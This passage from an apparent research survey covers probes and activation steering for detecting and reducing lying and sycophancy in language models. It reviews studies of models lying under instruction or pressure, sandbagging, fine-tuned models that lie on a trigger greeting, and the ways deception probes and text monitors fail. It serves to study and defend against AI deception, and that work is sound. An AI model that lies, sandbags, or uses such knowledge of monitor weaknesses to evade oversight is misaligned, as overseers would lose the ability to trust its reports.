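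Neither explanation is convincing as it stands. The probe that reached 0.83 was itself a logistic regression on the full residual stream. Pandey cites an ordinary cosine of about 0.1 between full probes as a sign of overfitting, but probes that transfer almost perfectly can have cosines that low. The paper also describes the prompts for the two tasks as identical in format, but in one the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", while the other is a question about whether a statement is true or false.

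A more important difference is what the probes were trained to detect. Pandey reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has replied, and labels it by whether the user is wrong. Ying and colleagues read the model's answer and label it by whether the model abandoned its original view. Both results could be right, because a model might represent a user's mistake in the same way as any other false statement but represent its own decision to agree differently. A signal that the user is wrong should also be present when the model corrects them, so it can't by itself distinguish a sycophantic lie from an honest reply.

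Another of Pandey's results fits the same interpretation. Training two models to prefer correcting users over agreeing with them cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but changed probe transfer by no more than 0.026. A probe that detects the user's error should keep working regardless of how the model has learned to respond to that error.

Settling the dispute would require making both measurements with the same model and questions, and keeping only the cases where the user is wrong. Researchers could then test whether a direction fitted to plain falsehoods separates replies that agree from replies that correct the user. If it does, sycophancy shares a representation with other lies. If it only separates wrong claims from right ones at the end of the prompt, the models share a way of recognising errors, and the gap that Ying and colleagues found remains.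 Fitting the direction with both logistic regression and a difference of means would also test Pandey's claim about overfitting. Neither paper reports this comparison.

### The case for specialised probes

Natarajan and colleagues recommend giving up on a universal detector and matching probes to the kinds of deception that matter most to their users. Their argument depends on the best wording for an instruction pair differing between datasets. The large effect of wording doesn't alone support specialisation, because a single wording might be best for every dataset.

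They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma-2-9B.

| Instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default pair for every dataset | 0.689 |
| One pair for every dataset, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

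The largest gain came on a part of MASK that tests known facts, where training the probe on an instruction pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is asked whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about outright lying did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie, which would explain an AUROC below 0.5.

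The last row of the table looks better than anyone could expect in practice, because it reports the best of many probes, chosen after seeing the scores. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each dataset randomly in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 types, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the default probe for 12. This test favours the matching probes somewhat, because the new data also came from prompts that asked for the relevant type of deception.

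Six of the 16 probes probably detect much the same feature. These are the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, whose scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another. Many of the other probes also detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery easily. These results fit a few partly shared directions better than a separate direction for each type of deception. Specialisation also has limits, since even using the best pair for each dataset left the mean AUROC well below that of probes trained directly on the data.

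### Collapse and recovery under changes of style

Kumar tested four hypotheses about how Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters represent deception. The first three are that deception is represented as a single direction, a subspace of a few dimensions, or a cone, which is like a subspace except that the opposite of a deceptive direction is not also deceptive. The fourth is that probes respond to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, rather than to deception.

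The evidence is clearly against entropy as an explanation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.45 in absolute value, and removing entropy's influence from the activations lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The evidence about the geometry is weaker. Kumar rejects a single direction partly because the first principal component of the activations gives AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five components together give at least 0.90. But the direction in which the activations vary most is not necessarily the best one for detecting deception. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

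Transfer between datasets is a better test. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on deliberately wrong answers to factual questions scored 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own belief. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.774 on the wrong answers. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test dataset did not help on average. The layer's exact effect is uncertain, though, because the paper's average before retraining is 0.602, while the scores in its transfer table average 0.42.

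Kumar looked for a subspace by comparing the principal components of the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations with those of the same differences after randomly flipping their signs. No component passed this test in any model. This result was almost inevitable if the analysis subtracted the average first, as principal component analysis normally does. That step removes whatever the differences have in common but barely changes the flipped data, whose average is already close to zero. The real components would then look no larger than the random ones. The reported ratios between the two are consistent with this explanation, because none is above 1. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether deception has a subspace, and Kumar accepts that it leaves the cone hypothesis unresolved.

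Kumar's experiments on style also show how narrow training data affects probes. Kumar trained probes on plain answers and tested them on answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot. From the smallest of the four models to the largest, mean AUROC was 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which may change their activations more. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four.

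| Probe, tested on the four unseen styles | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain answers, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Trained on plain answers, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trained on plain answers and four other styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Varied training accounts for only about 0.06 of the rise from 0.49 to 0.98 in the larger model. Kumar used a different layer in the second experiment, and at that layer the probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.92.

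It is also uncertain what the recovered probe detects. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie when told to. On plain answers, probes detected these failed lies as well as the successful ones. Kumar concludes that the probes may be detecting the instruction to deceive. If so, training on several styles taught them to detect that instruction however the answer was phrased, which would not help them detect a lie the model had not been told to tell.

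### Choosing which parts of the activations to use

A probe might also transfer badly because it weights the wrong parts of the activations, even if its training data contain the necessary information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on three other datasets: sandbagging, the insider trader's report on its trade, and its answer to a follow-up question.

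They computed the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing activations. For each test dataset, they then added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on that dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data, so the test labels affected only which components it could use. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the insider-trading report and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the follow-up question, which left less room for improvement.

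The narrow training data therefore contained a direction that worked on other datasets, but its labels did not indicate which one. On the two harder datasets, neither choosing the components that varied most nor choosing those that the original probe weighted most heavily found it. The original probe seems to have relied on features specific to role-playing.

The search needs labelled examples, so it cannot help with an unfamiliar kind of lie. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that uses only the training data. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-playing examples, described the contrast between them, and rated how likely it was to hold in other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading report, 78% of the improvement found by the search. On sandbagging it reached only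 0.662, or 25% of the improvement. These results come from one model and one training dataset.

The components the search selected also differed between the test datasets. When Yoo and Skapars ran it on all the examples in each dataset, it selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five appeared in more than one selection. If selections of those sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, three or four would appear in more than one on average, so there is little sign that one set of components works for all three datasets. However, this kind of search can leave out a useful component if it has already selected others that do a similar job.

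## Checking that the probe reads dishonesty and not something else

A probe that works on several kinds of lie may still be detecting something that happens to accompany all of them. Al Zami and colleagues give an example from Liars' Bench, using Llama-3.3-70B's replies to questions about hazardous knowledge. Of the 139 lies, 125 falsely deny knowing the answer, whereas only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies deny knowing it. A rule that scores every denial 1 and every other reply 0 therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe with the same AUROC on these data may have learned nothing more than this rule.

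The table lists features that often accompany lies, a control for each, and the result that would show a probe depends on that feature.

| What the probe may detect | Control | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a denial | Compare lies and honest replies that are the same sentence | AUROC falls to what random directions reach |
| Style | Test on styles missing from the training data | AUROC falls when the style changes |
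| Length | Match the lengths of lies and honest replies | AUROC falls once the lengths match |
| Text probability | Make the false answer more probable than the true one | AUROC is below 0.5 |
| Topic | Train a text classifier on the questions alone | The classifier does about as well as the probe |
| The instruction to lie | Compare lies with honest answers given under the same instruction | AUROC is near 0.5 |
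| Obeying or breaking instructions | Make the true answer break an unrelated instruction | AUROC is below 0.5 |
| Giving in to the user | Test on matters of opinion, where no fact is at stake | The probe still separates the replies |
| Visible traces of fine-tuning | Run the unmodified model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts | The unmodified model's activations separate the labels too |

### Balanced and reversed test sets

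Researchers can use two kinds of test set to separate lying from another feature: a balanced set, where the feature is equally common among lies and honest answers, and a reversed set, where it accompanies the honest answers instead of the lies. Suppose a probe's score rises by 1 for a lie and by 2 for improbable text. On a balanced set where half of each group is improbable, the lies score 1 or 3 and the honest answers score 0 or 2. The AUROC is 0.75, which shows that the probe responds to lies. On a reversed set, every lie scores 1 and every honest answer scores 2. The AUROC is 0, which shows that the probe responds more strongly to improbable text than to lies.

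Von Klinski and colleagues built three reversed sets. To reverse text probability, they showed the model a series of wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which made a false answer the likelier continuation. To separate truth from a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not express it. For compliance, they asked a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks that instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

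Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one of the three tests. The probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the data are the likely cause. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, and it passed all three tests. The added examples closely resemble the compliance test, so passing that test is less surprising than passing the other two. The probability test varies more than probability, because its scoring rule also gives the model a reason to answer falsely. A probe that fails this test may be responding to that incentive rather than to probability.

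The instruction to lie is the hardest feature to remove from instruction pairs. As a control, researchers can use cases where a model was told to lie but answered truthfully. EleutherAI built the probe for its contest entry this way. It took the average activation for lies told under an instruction to lie and subtracted the average for honest answers given under the same instruction. Both groups contain the instruction, so it should largely cancel out. But the model may answer honestly mainly on certain questions, such as those where it finds no convincing false answer, and the difference between the averages would then partly reflect differences between the questions.

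A shared template can also make transfer look better than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on lies that Qwen2.5-1.5B told about one subject (geography, science or history), with 12 facts per subject. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the two subjects it was not trained on. However, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

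Another test in the same paper changed both the template and the model. To compare models whose activations have different coordinates, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to those for 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on the fiction game in one model and tested on a bluffing game in another, or the reverse, had a mean AUROC of 0.821. So the fiction template can't explain all of the transfer. But the bluffing prompt also asks the model to make the user believe something false, so a probe that detects instructions to deceive could work on both games.

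Such prompts also differ in length, and controlling for length can create new problems. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the prompts for lies. A probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones. But for a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0. Either the probe had relied on length or the filler disturbed Phi-3's activations, and Nyoma does not determine which.

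Removing examples can equalize length without adding filler text. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, dropped conversations until the sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones had the same average length. They also controlled for the topic, the number of turns and the phrases users pushed back with, though they accept that subtler differences probably remain.

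Their experiment also tests whether a probe detects falsehood or just giving in. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. In opinion sycophancy, it first takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's view, so it need not say anything false. A probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma probe may therefore be detecting that the model gave in, although it could still be detecting dishonesty if the endorsement was insincere. Because the results differ between the two models, a probe that passes a control on one can't be assumed to pass it on the other.

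### Random labels

Even with well-matched examples, a probe may do well because it is flexible enough to memorise the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A word such as "run" might always count as an adverb, so a probe could do well only by memorising which tag belonged to which word. They defined

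selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the neural network's score is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, because the network could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as the real ones.

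To adapt the control to lies, researchers must tie the random labels to something that appears in both the training and test data. If they label unrelated examples by coin toss, any probe will score about 50% on held-out examples, however badly it overfits. If the same questions appear in both sets, for instance, researchers could give each question a random label that applies to all its answers. A high score would then show that the probe can recognise individual questions, which could also help it on the real task if some questions attract more lies than others.

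Low selectivity can come from the activations as well as from the probe memorising the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on a control task when the language model had random weights than when it was trained. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a fairly trivial task. Control tasks are therefore most useful for comparing types of probe on the same activations, such as a linear probe and the much larger designs that read many tokens and layers.

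### Random directions

A direction built without labels has no training accuracy to compare with a control task, so Al Zami and colleagues compare it with random directions. They score the same responses with 1,000 random directions and record the range that contains the middle 95% of the AUROCs. They count a direction's AUROC as evidence only if it is above this range.

Comparing a direction with random directions is a much stricter test than checking whether its AUROC exceeds 0.5. On all of Llama's replies to the hazardous questions, the range of AUROCs for random directions extends to 0.926 at the middle layer, so even a direction that scores 0.9 might be no better than a random one. On a smaller set of 78 lies and 112 honest replies, the range extends to 0.733. With groups this size, scores unrelated to the labels would rarely exceed about 0.58. Random directions can score higher because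 the activations of the two groups differ in many ways, including by the subject of the question, and a random direction picks up some of these differences.

Al Zami and colleagues also used a comparison closer to how they built their own directions. Their widened persona direction contrasts 12 deceptive characters with 13 honest ones. They chose 35 other characters at random, had Llama play them, and divided them into groups of the same sizes. If the choice of characters matters, the direction from the deceptive and honest groups should outperform those from the arbitrary groups.

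The chosen characters did better than random groups of characters on average over five datasets from Liars' Bench, with an AUROC of 0.899 compared with at most 0.814. They also did better on lies from a separate collection, at 0.977 against 0.955. Al Zami and colleagues had added ten characters because the original direction failed on the hazardous questions, but the widened direction's score on those questions, 0.912, was within the range for random groups, which reached 0.938. Adding the ten characters raised the five-dataset average by 0.101, which was also within the range that adding random characters produced.

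### The same sentence, true and false

The strictest control for wording is to keep only identical replies. Llama answered "I do not know the answer." to 190 of the hazardous questions. In 78 cases it did know the answer, so the reply was a lie, and in 112 it did not. On these replies, the three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, below the 0.733 that random directions reach. Most of their success on the full dataset therefore seems to come from detecting the wording of a denial.

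Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for whether the model knows the answer, without using any lies:

1. Collect 60 general questions that a model of this size can answer with certainty and 60 that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details about real places.
2. Put each question into the benchmark's format, which asks only whether the model knows the answer.
3. Supply the same denial after every question, once in each of two wordings, and average the activations over its tokens. This gives 240 activations.
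4. Subtract the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the known ones.

Both sides of the subtraction use the same replies, so the wording can't produce the difference. The table compares this knowledge direction with other detectors on identical replies from four models, except that Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.

| Model | Lies, honest replies | Top of the random range | Widened persona direction | Instruction-pair probe | Knowledge direction |
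|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78, 112 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494, 729 | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435, 128 | 0.584 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34, 85 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly exceeds the random range on Mistral, exceeds it by less on Llama and barely exceeds it on Qwen. It fails on Gemma, but 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion. A persona direction also worked on Mistral, where the original version without the ten extra characters reached 0.784, so wording alone can't explain its success there. On Llama, an ordinary instruction-pair probe did about as well as the knowledge direction, so the latter's more complex construction gave no clear advantage.

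Another test is to remove the part of the probe's direction that reflects wording. Al Zami and colleagues measured how activations differ between denials and claims of knowledge, then removed that component from the knowledge direction. On Llama's full set of replies, the AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so the high score had depended on the wording. On the identical replies, it hardly changed, from 0.793 to 0.792.

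Even when the replies are identical, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction could separate them by the topic or form of the question. The questions used to build the knowledge direction have the same weakness. A text classifier could tell the known ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a second, more closely matched set. The direction from the second set was almost the same as the first (cosine 0.99) and scored 0.796 on Llama's identical replies. The result therefore doesn't depend on particular questions, but both sets could share the same confound.

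To test whether the division into known and unanswerable questions mattered, Al Zami and colleagues also built 1,000 directions from balanced splits of the same questions. None matched the knowledge direction on the same replies. They had originally planned to use a different random split, and chose this comparison after that one proved uninformative.

They conclude that the direction may detect what the model knows, but that the experiment does not establish this. Nobody can answer the questions used to build the direction, whereas the honest denials are replies to questions that have answers Llama doesn't know. Even if the direction does detect knowledge, it isn't a general detector of dishonesty. When the reply is fixed as "I do not know", a model that knows the answer is lying, but a model that knows the answer and states it correctly is being honest.

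### Running the unmodified model on a fine-tuned liar

Fine-tuned models need a separate control because fine-tuning changes both what the model writes and the computation that produces it. A probe that seems to detect an internal sign of lying may instead be detecting differences in the text. To check, Al Zami and colleagues ran the original model, without the fine-tuning, on the fine-tuned model's transcripts. The original model never learned the secret, so any difference in its activations between the lies and the honest replies must come from the text.

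The Soft Trigger models failed as a test of internal signals because the cue for lying is visible in the transcript. For a version of Llama that lies when it sees a certain greeting, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.943 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.937 on the unmodified model's. Both scores were above the random range for their model. Even a perfect score on these lies would show little about the model's internal state.

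The results for Gender Secret were more encouraging on Llama. The direction scored 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations, just above a random range that reached 0.824, but only 0.629 on the unmodified model's. The signal therefore depends on something that fine-tuning changed, though not necessarily dishonesty, because the lies and honest replies also differ in topic. When the researchers rebuilt the direction without the benchmark's template, it scored 0.747 and no longer exceeded the random range. The original direction scored 0.440 on Mistral's version of Gender Secret, so the encouraging evidence comes from one model and one way of building the direction.

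### What a text monitor can already detect

Comparing a probe with a black-box monitor shows whether reading activations catches lies that reading the text would miss. A probe can help even if it is the worse detector by itself. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies. A probe that catches 60, including 15 of the 20 that the monitor missed, raises the total to 95. A probe that catches 80, but only one of those 20, raises it to 81. The second probe is much less useful despite its higher recall, assuming that both add the same number of false alarms.

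*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares a monitor that reads only text with one that also receives a probe's score for each token. Existing deception probes gave a "weak but encouraging" improvement. Because both monitors read the text, the improvement reflects what the probe adds to it. This doesn't show that the added information concerns dishonesty, since a probe that detected the model's uncertainty, for example, could also help.

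Results from other comparisons vary with the task. *Telling FIBS* cites earlier work in which probes matched or beat text monitors at detecting lies told in response to unsafe requests, and at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its response would be safe. It also cites a study in which white-box methods did not help an AI agent audit other models for misalignment.

How well a probe compares with a text baseline depends on how strong the baseline is. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a classifier based on word frequencies did significantly worse than an attention probe, so word frequencies can't fully explain the probe's success. A language model can use much more of the information in the text. In that paper, many combinations of a probe and a language-model monitor did better than either alone, but combining the probe with a small prompted model,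 Gemma-3-1B, gave much worse results than the probe alone.

A text monitor can also detect lies when the text seems to contain no evidence of them. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each. The researchers kept 60 questions that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always answered incorrectly, and paired each with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." This reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others. Three language models from different families judged the conversations and achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, although every reply was the same.

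The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate Gemma's. When EleutherAI removed the replies and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answers, its responses predicted the labels about as well as its judgements of the full conversations had. Whether Qwen could answer correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among only the questions whose answers Qwen knew, or only those it didn't, the remaining separation was indistinguishable from chance. When one of the two models didn't know an answer, the other didn't either about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% overall.

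An AUROC of 0.79 on identical replies may not require access to the model's internals, since judges without that access came close to it in a similar test. The scores aren't directly comparable, though, because EleutherAI used trivia and Al Zami and colleagues used hazardous questions, on which the judge in Liars' Bench could not detect the false denials. A fair comparison would give judges the same questions as the probe, both with and without the replies.

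EleutherAI's judges performed at chance when a model denied something about itself and there was no outside fact to check. Such denials are therefore a better test of whether a probe adds something that shared knowledge can't provide. The team also noticed anecdotally that models sometimes hedge or build up to an answer before asserting something they know is false, but deny something true with less preparation. A judge or a probe could exploit these habits, so the wording of honest and dishonest answers needs to be matched even when the lies are about a model's own secrets.

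### A checklist for testing a probe

Researchers can run these checks roughly in order of effort. The last column gives the strongest claim that passing each one supports.

| Step | Check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train the same type of probe on random labels tied to something that recurs, such as the question | The score on the real labels isn't explained by memorising that feature |
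| 2 | Compare the direction with random directions, and with directions built the same way from arbitrary groups | The choice of examples produced a better direction than chance would |
| 3 | Train simple text classifiers on the replies and on the questions separately | The wording or topic cues those classifiers can use don't account for the whole score |
| 4 | Match length and style, then test on identical replies | The probe uses more than the way a reply is written |
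| 5 | Test lies against honest answers under the same instruction to lie, and use reversed sets for probability and compliance | The probe isn't merely detecting the instruction, and neither probability nor compliance outweighs its response to lies |
| 6 | For a fine-tuned liar, run the unmodified model on the same transcripts | The signal depends on a change inside the fine-tuned model |
| 7 | Give a strong text monitor the probe's scores, and compare its performance with and without them | The probe adds useful information to what that monitor gets from the text |
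| 8 | Repeat the checks on other models and on kinds of lie that played no part in designing the probe | The earlier claims also hold for those models and lies |

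## Steering a model towards honest answers

A probe can flag a dishonest answer but leaves the answer unchanged. Steering uses the same kind of direction to change the answer as the model writes it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, followed a typical procedure with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B:

1. Write contrasting examples. In each of 50 scenarios, the system prompt describes a mistake the model made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One version of the prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other by telling it to deflect.
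2. Have the model answer under both versions, and average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer.
3. Fit a direction that separates the honest answers from the dishonest ones, here by logistic regression.
4. Choose a layer, the tokens to change and a strength. The researchers tried every layer with several strengths.
5. Generate answers to new scenarios with steering switched on, and evaluate them. A second language model rated the honesty and the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100.

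They chose the setting with the highest honesty score among those that kept coherence to at least 90% of its level under an honest prompt. They seem to have chosen it using the same 112 test scenarios whose scores they report, so those scores are probably a little too high.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let *u* be a direction of length 1 that points towards honesty, so that u·h measures how far an activation *h* already lies in that direction. The simplest operation adds a scaled steering vector *v*, which can be *u* itself:

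h′ = h + αv

A second operation removes the component of the activation along *u*:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

A third moves the projection to a chosen target *t*:

h′ = h + (t − u·h)u

Suppose activations have two coordinates and *u* is (1, 0). One token leans towards dishonesty and another towards honesty.

| Operation | Dishonest token, (−2, 3) | Honest token, (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3u | (1, 3) | (7, 1) |
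| Remove the component along u | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Move the projection to 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |

Addition moves both tokens by the same amount, wherever they started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises addition because the resulting behaviour depends on how much of it was already present, as well as on the steering strength. Setting tokens to a target value removes this dependence, but in the example it makes the honest token less honest. Moving only the tokens below some threshold would avoid this.

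Removing a direction is better suited to testing whether a model uses it than to making the model honest, because removal erases the signal for honesty along with the signal for dishonesty. A projection of zero also may not be neutral. If honest answers have an average projection of 5 and dishonest ones an average of 1, removal sets every token's projection to 0, which is further from the honest average than the dishonest average is.

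### The same strength at different layers

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that the length of the residual stream vector generally increases exponentially from layer to layer. A steering vector large enough to disrupt an early layer may therefore have little effect at a later one. In this invented example, the "gap" is the distance between the average projections of honest and dishonest answers.

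| | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical activation | 10 | 80 |
| Gap between honest and dishonest answers | 2 | 16 |
| A vector of length 4, as a share of the activation | 40% | 5% |
| A vector of length 4, in gaps | 2 | 0.25 |
| A vector one gap long, as a share of the activation | 20% | 20% |

The vector's size relative to the residual stream matters because models such as Llama rescale the stream before each layer uses it. If a researcher added a vector of length 4 at every layer, layer 10 might look like the best place to steer only because the residual stream was smaller there.

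Measuring strength in units taken from each layer reduces the problem. Herbster and colleagues use the distance between the two averages as their unit, so a strength of 1 with plain addition moves an activation by that distance. Panickssery and colleagues leave their vectors at their natural size in each layer, but they searched for the best layer with one fixed multiplier, which they acknowledge could have skewed the choice.

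### The first methods and what they measured

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a discrepancy in LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, a probe could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. They tried to close this gap by changing the outputs of selected attention heads. First they trained a linear probe on each head and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these, they took the direction θ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. They then changed the head's output *z* at every step of generation:

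z′ = z + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and they settled on α = 15.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. A model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false, but it would score zero. Steering raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, and that of Vicuna, another tuned version, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of true answers rose even more, from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

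The gain was smaller on the original LLaMA-7B. With 5% of the questions available for fitting, steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Using both gave 51.4%.

Li and colleagues also compared directions on LLaMA-7B, choosing the best strength for each.

| Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
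| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| Weights of the trained probe | 34.8% |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 42.3% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so an arbitrary disturbance to the model doesn't explain the improvement. The difference of means steered the model much better than the probe's weights did, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

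TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular misconceptions, which Li and colleagues stress is only one aspect of truth, so none of these results measure lying. A model that repeats a myth may be unable to recall a better answer, so a higher score can reflect better recall of facts instead of more honest reporting. The same vectors also brought small gains on general knowledge tests, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

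*Representation Engineering* aimed at honesty more directly, although its main numbers also come from TruthfulQA. Zou and colleagues added a reading vector, which is the same for every input, and also built a contrast vector for each input. To build the contrast vector, they ran the input once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and took the difference between the two activations. They worked from the earliest chosen layer to the latest, because a change at one layer alters the activations used to compute the next vector. The extra runs more than triple the computation. A third method, LoRRA, avoids this extra computation by training small added matrices to produce a similar shift. The table gives accuracy at picking the true answer from several options.

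| Method | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Llama-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The contrast vector in effect amplifies an instruction to be truthful. The amplification seems to matter, because the instruction alone did not raise the models' accuracy.

Zou and colleagues interpret the models' low scores without steering as dishonesty, because a direction for truth identified the right options more often than the models did. But a model may favour a popular myth because the wording is common, without trying to misreport what it believes. Their demonstrations test something closer to lying. In one, a model told to lie placed the world's highest mountain in the United States, but it named Mount Everest when the researchers added the honesty vector. They report that adding the vector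 worked in every case they tried, but they don't give a success rate over a large set of lies.

Contrastive activation addition made it simpler to build a vector. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They took most of the questions from existing Anthropic test sets and had GPT-4 generate those on hallucination and refusal. For each question, they appended each answer letter in turn and read the activation at the letter:

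v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, letter for the behaviour) − h(question, letter for the opposite)]

The two texts in a pair differ in a single token, so most of what the question contributes cancels out. If "A" and "B" stand for the behaviour equally often, the effect of the letter cancels out too. The researchers then added the steering vector at every token after the user's prompt.

The experiments used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and covered seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy but not lying. On 50 held-out questions about hallucination, the 13B model gave the hallucinated option an average probability of 0.54. Adding the hallucination vector raised this to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Steering had a less predictable effect on sycophancy, where the average probability of the sycophantic option fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the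 sycophancy vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted. Subtracting the sycophancy vector also improved TruthfulQA scores slightly.

### Three methods tested on MASK

MASK is a more direct test of honesty because it compares the answers a model gives under pressure with those it gives when asked neutrally. Herbster and colleagues used it to compare three ways of applying their honesty direction. Let ρ = u·h be a token's projection, and let *m* be the boundary where the logistic regression's prediction changes from "dishonest" to "honest".

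- **Fixed addition** moves every token by α times the gap between the two averages.
- **Target projection** leaves a token alone if ρ is at least *m*. Otherwise it moves the projection to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for honest answers.
- **Mirror projection** also changes only tokens below *m*, and adds 2α(m − ρ) to the projection. With α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it started below it.

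Suppose honest answers have an average projection of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest answers have an average projection of −1, and the boundary is 1. Three tokens start with projections of −2, 0.8 and 4.

| Method | From −2 | From 0.8 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition, α = 1 | 2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Target projection, α = 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mirror projection, α = 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

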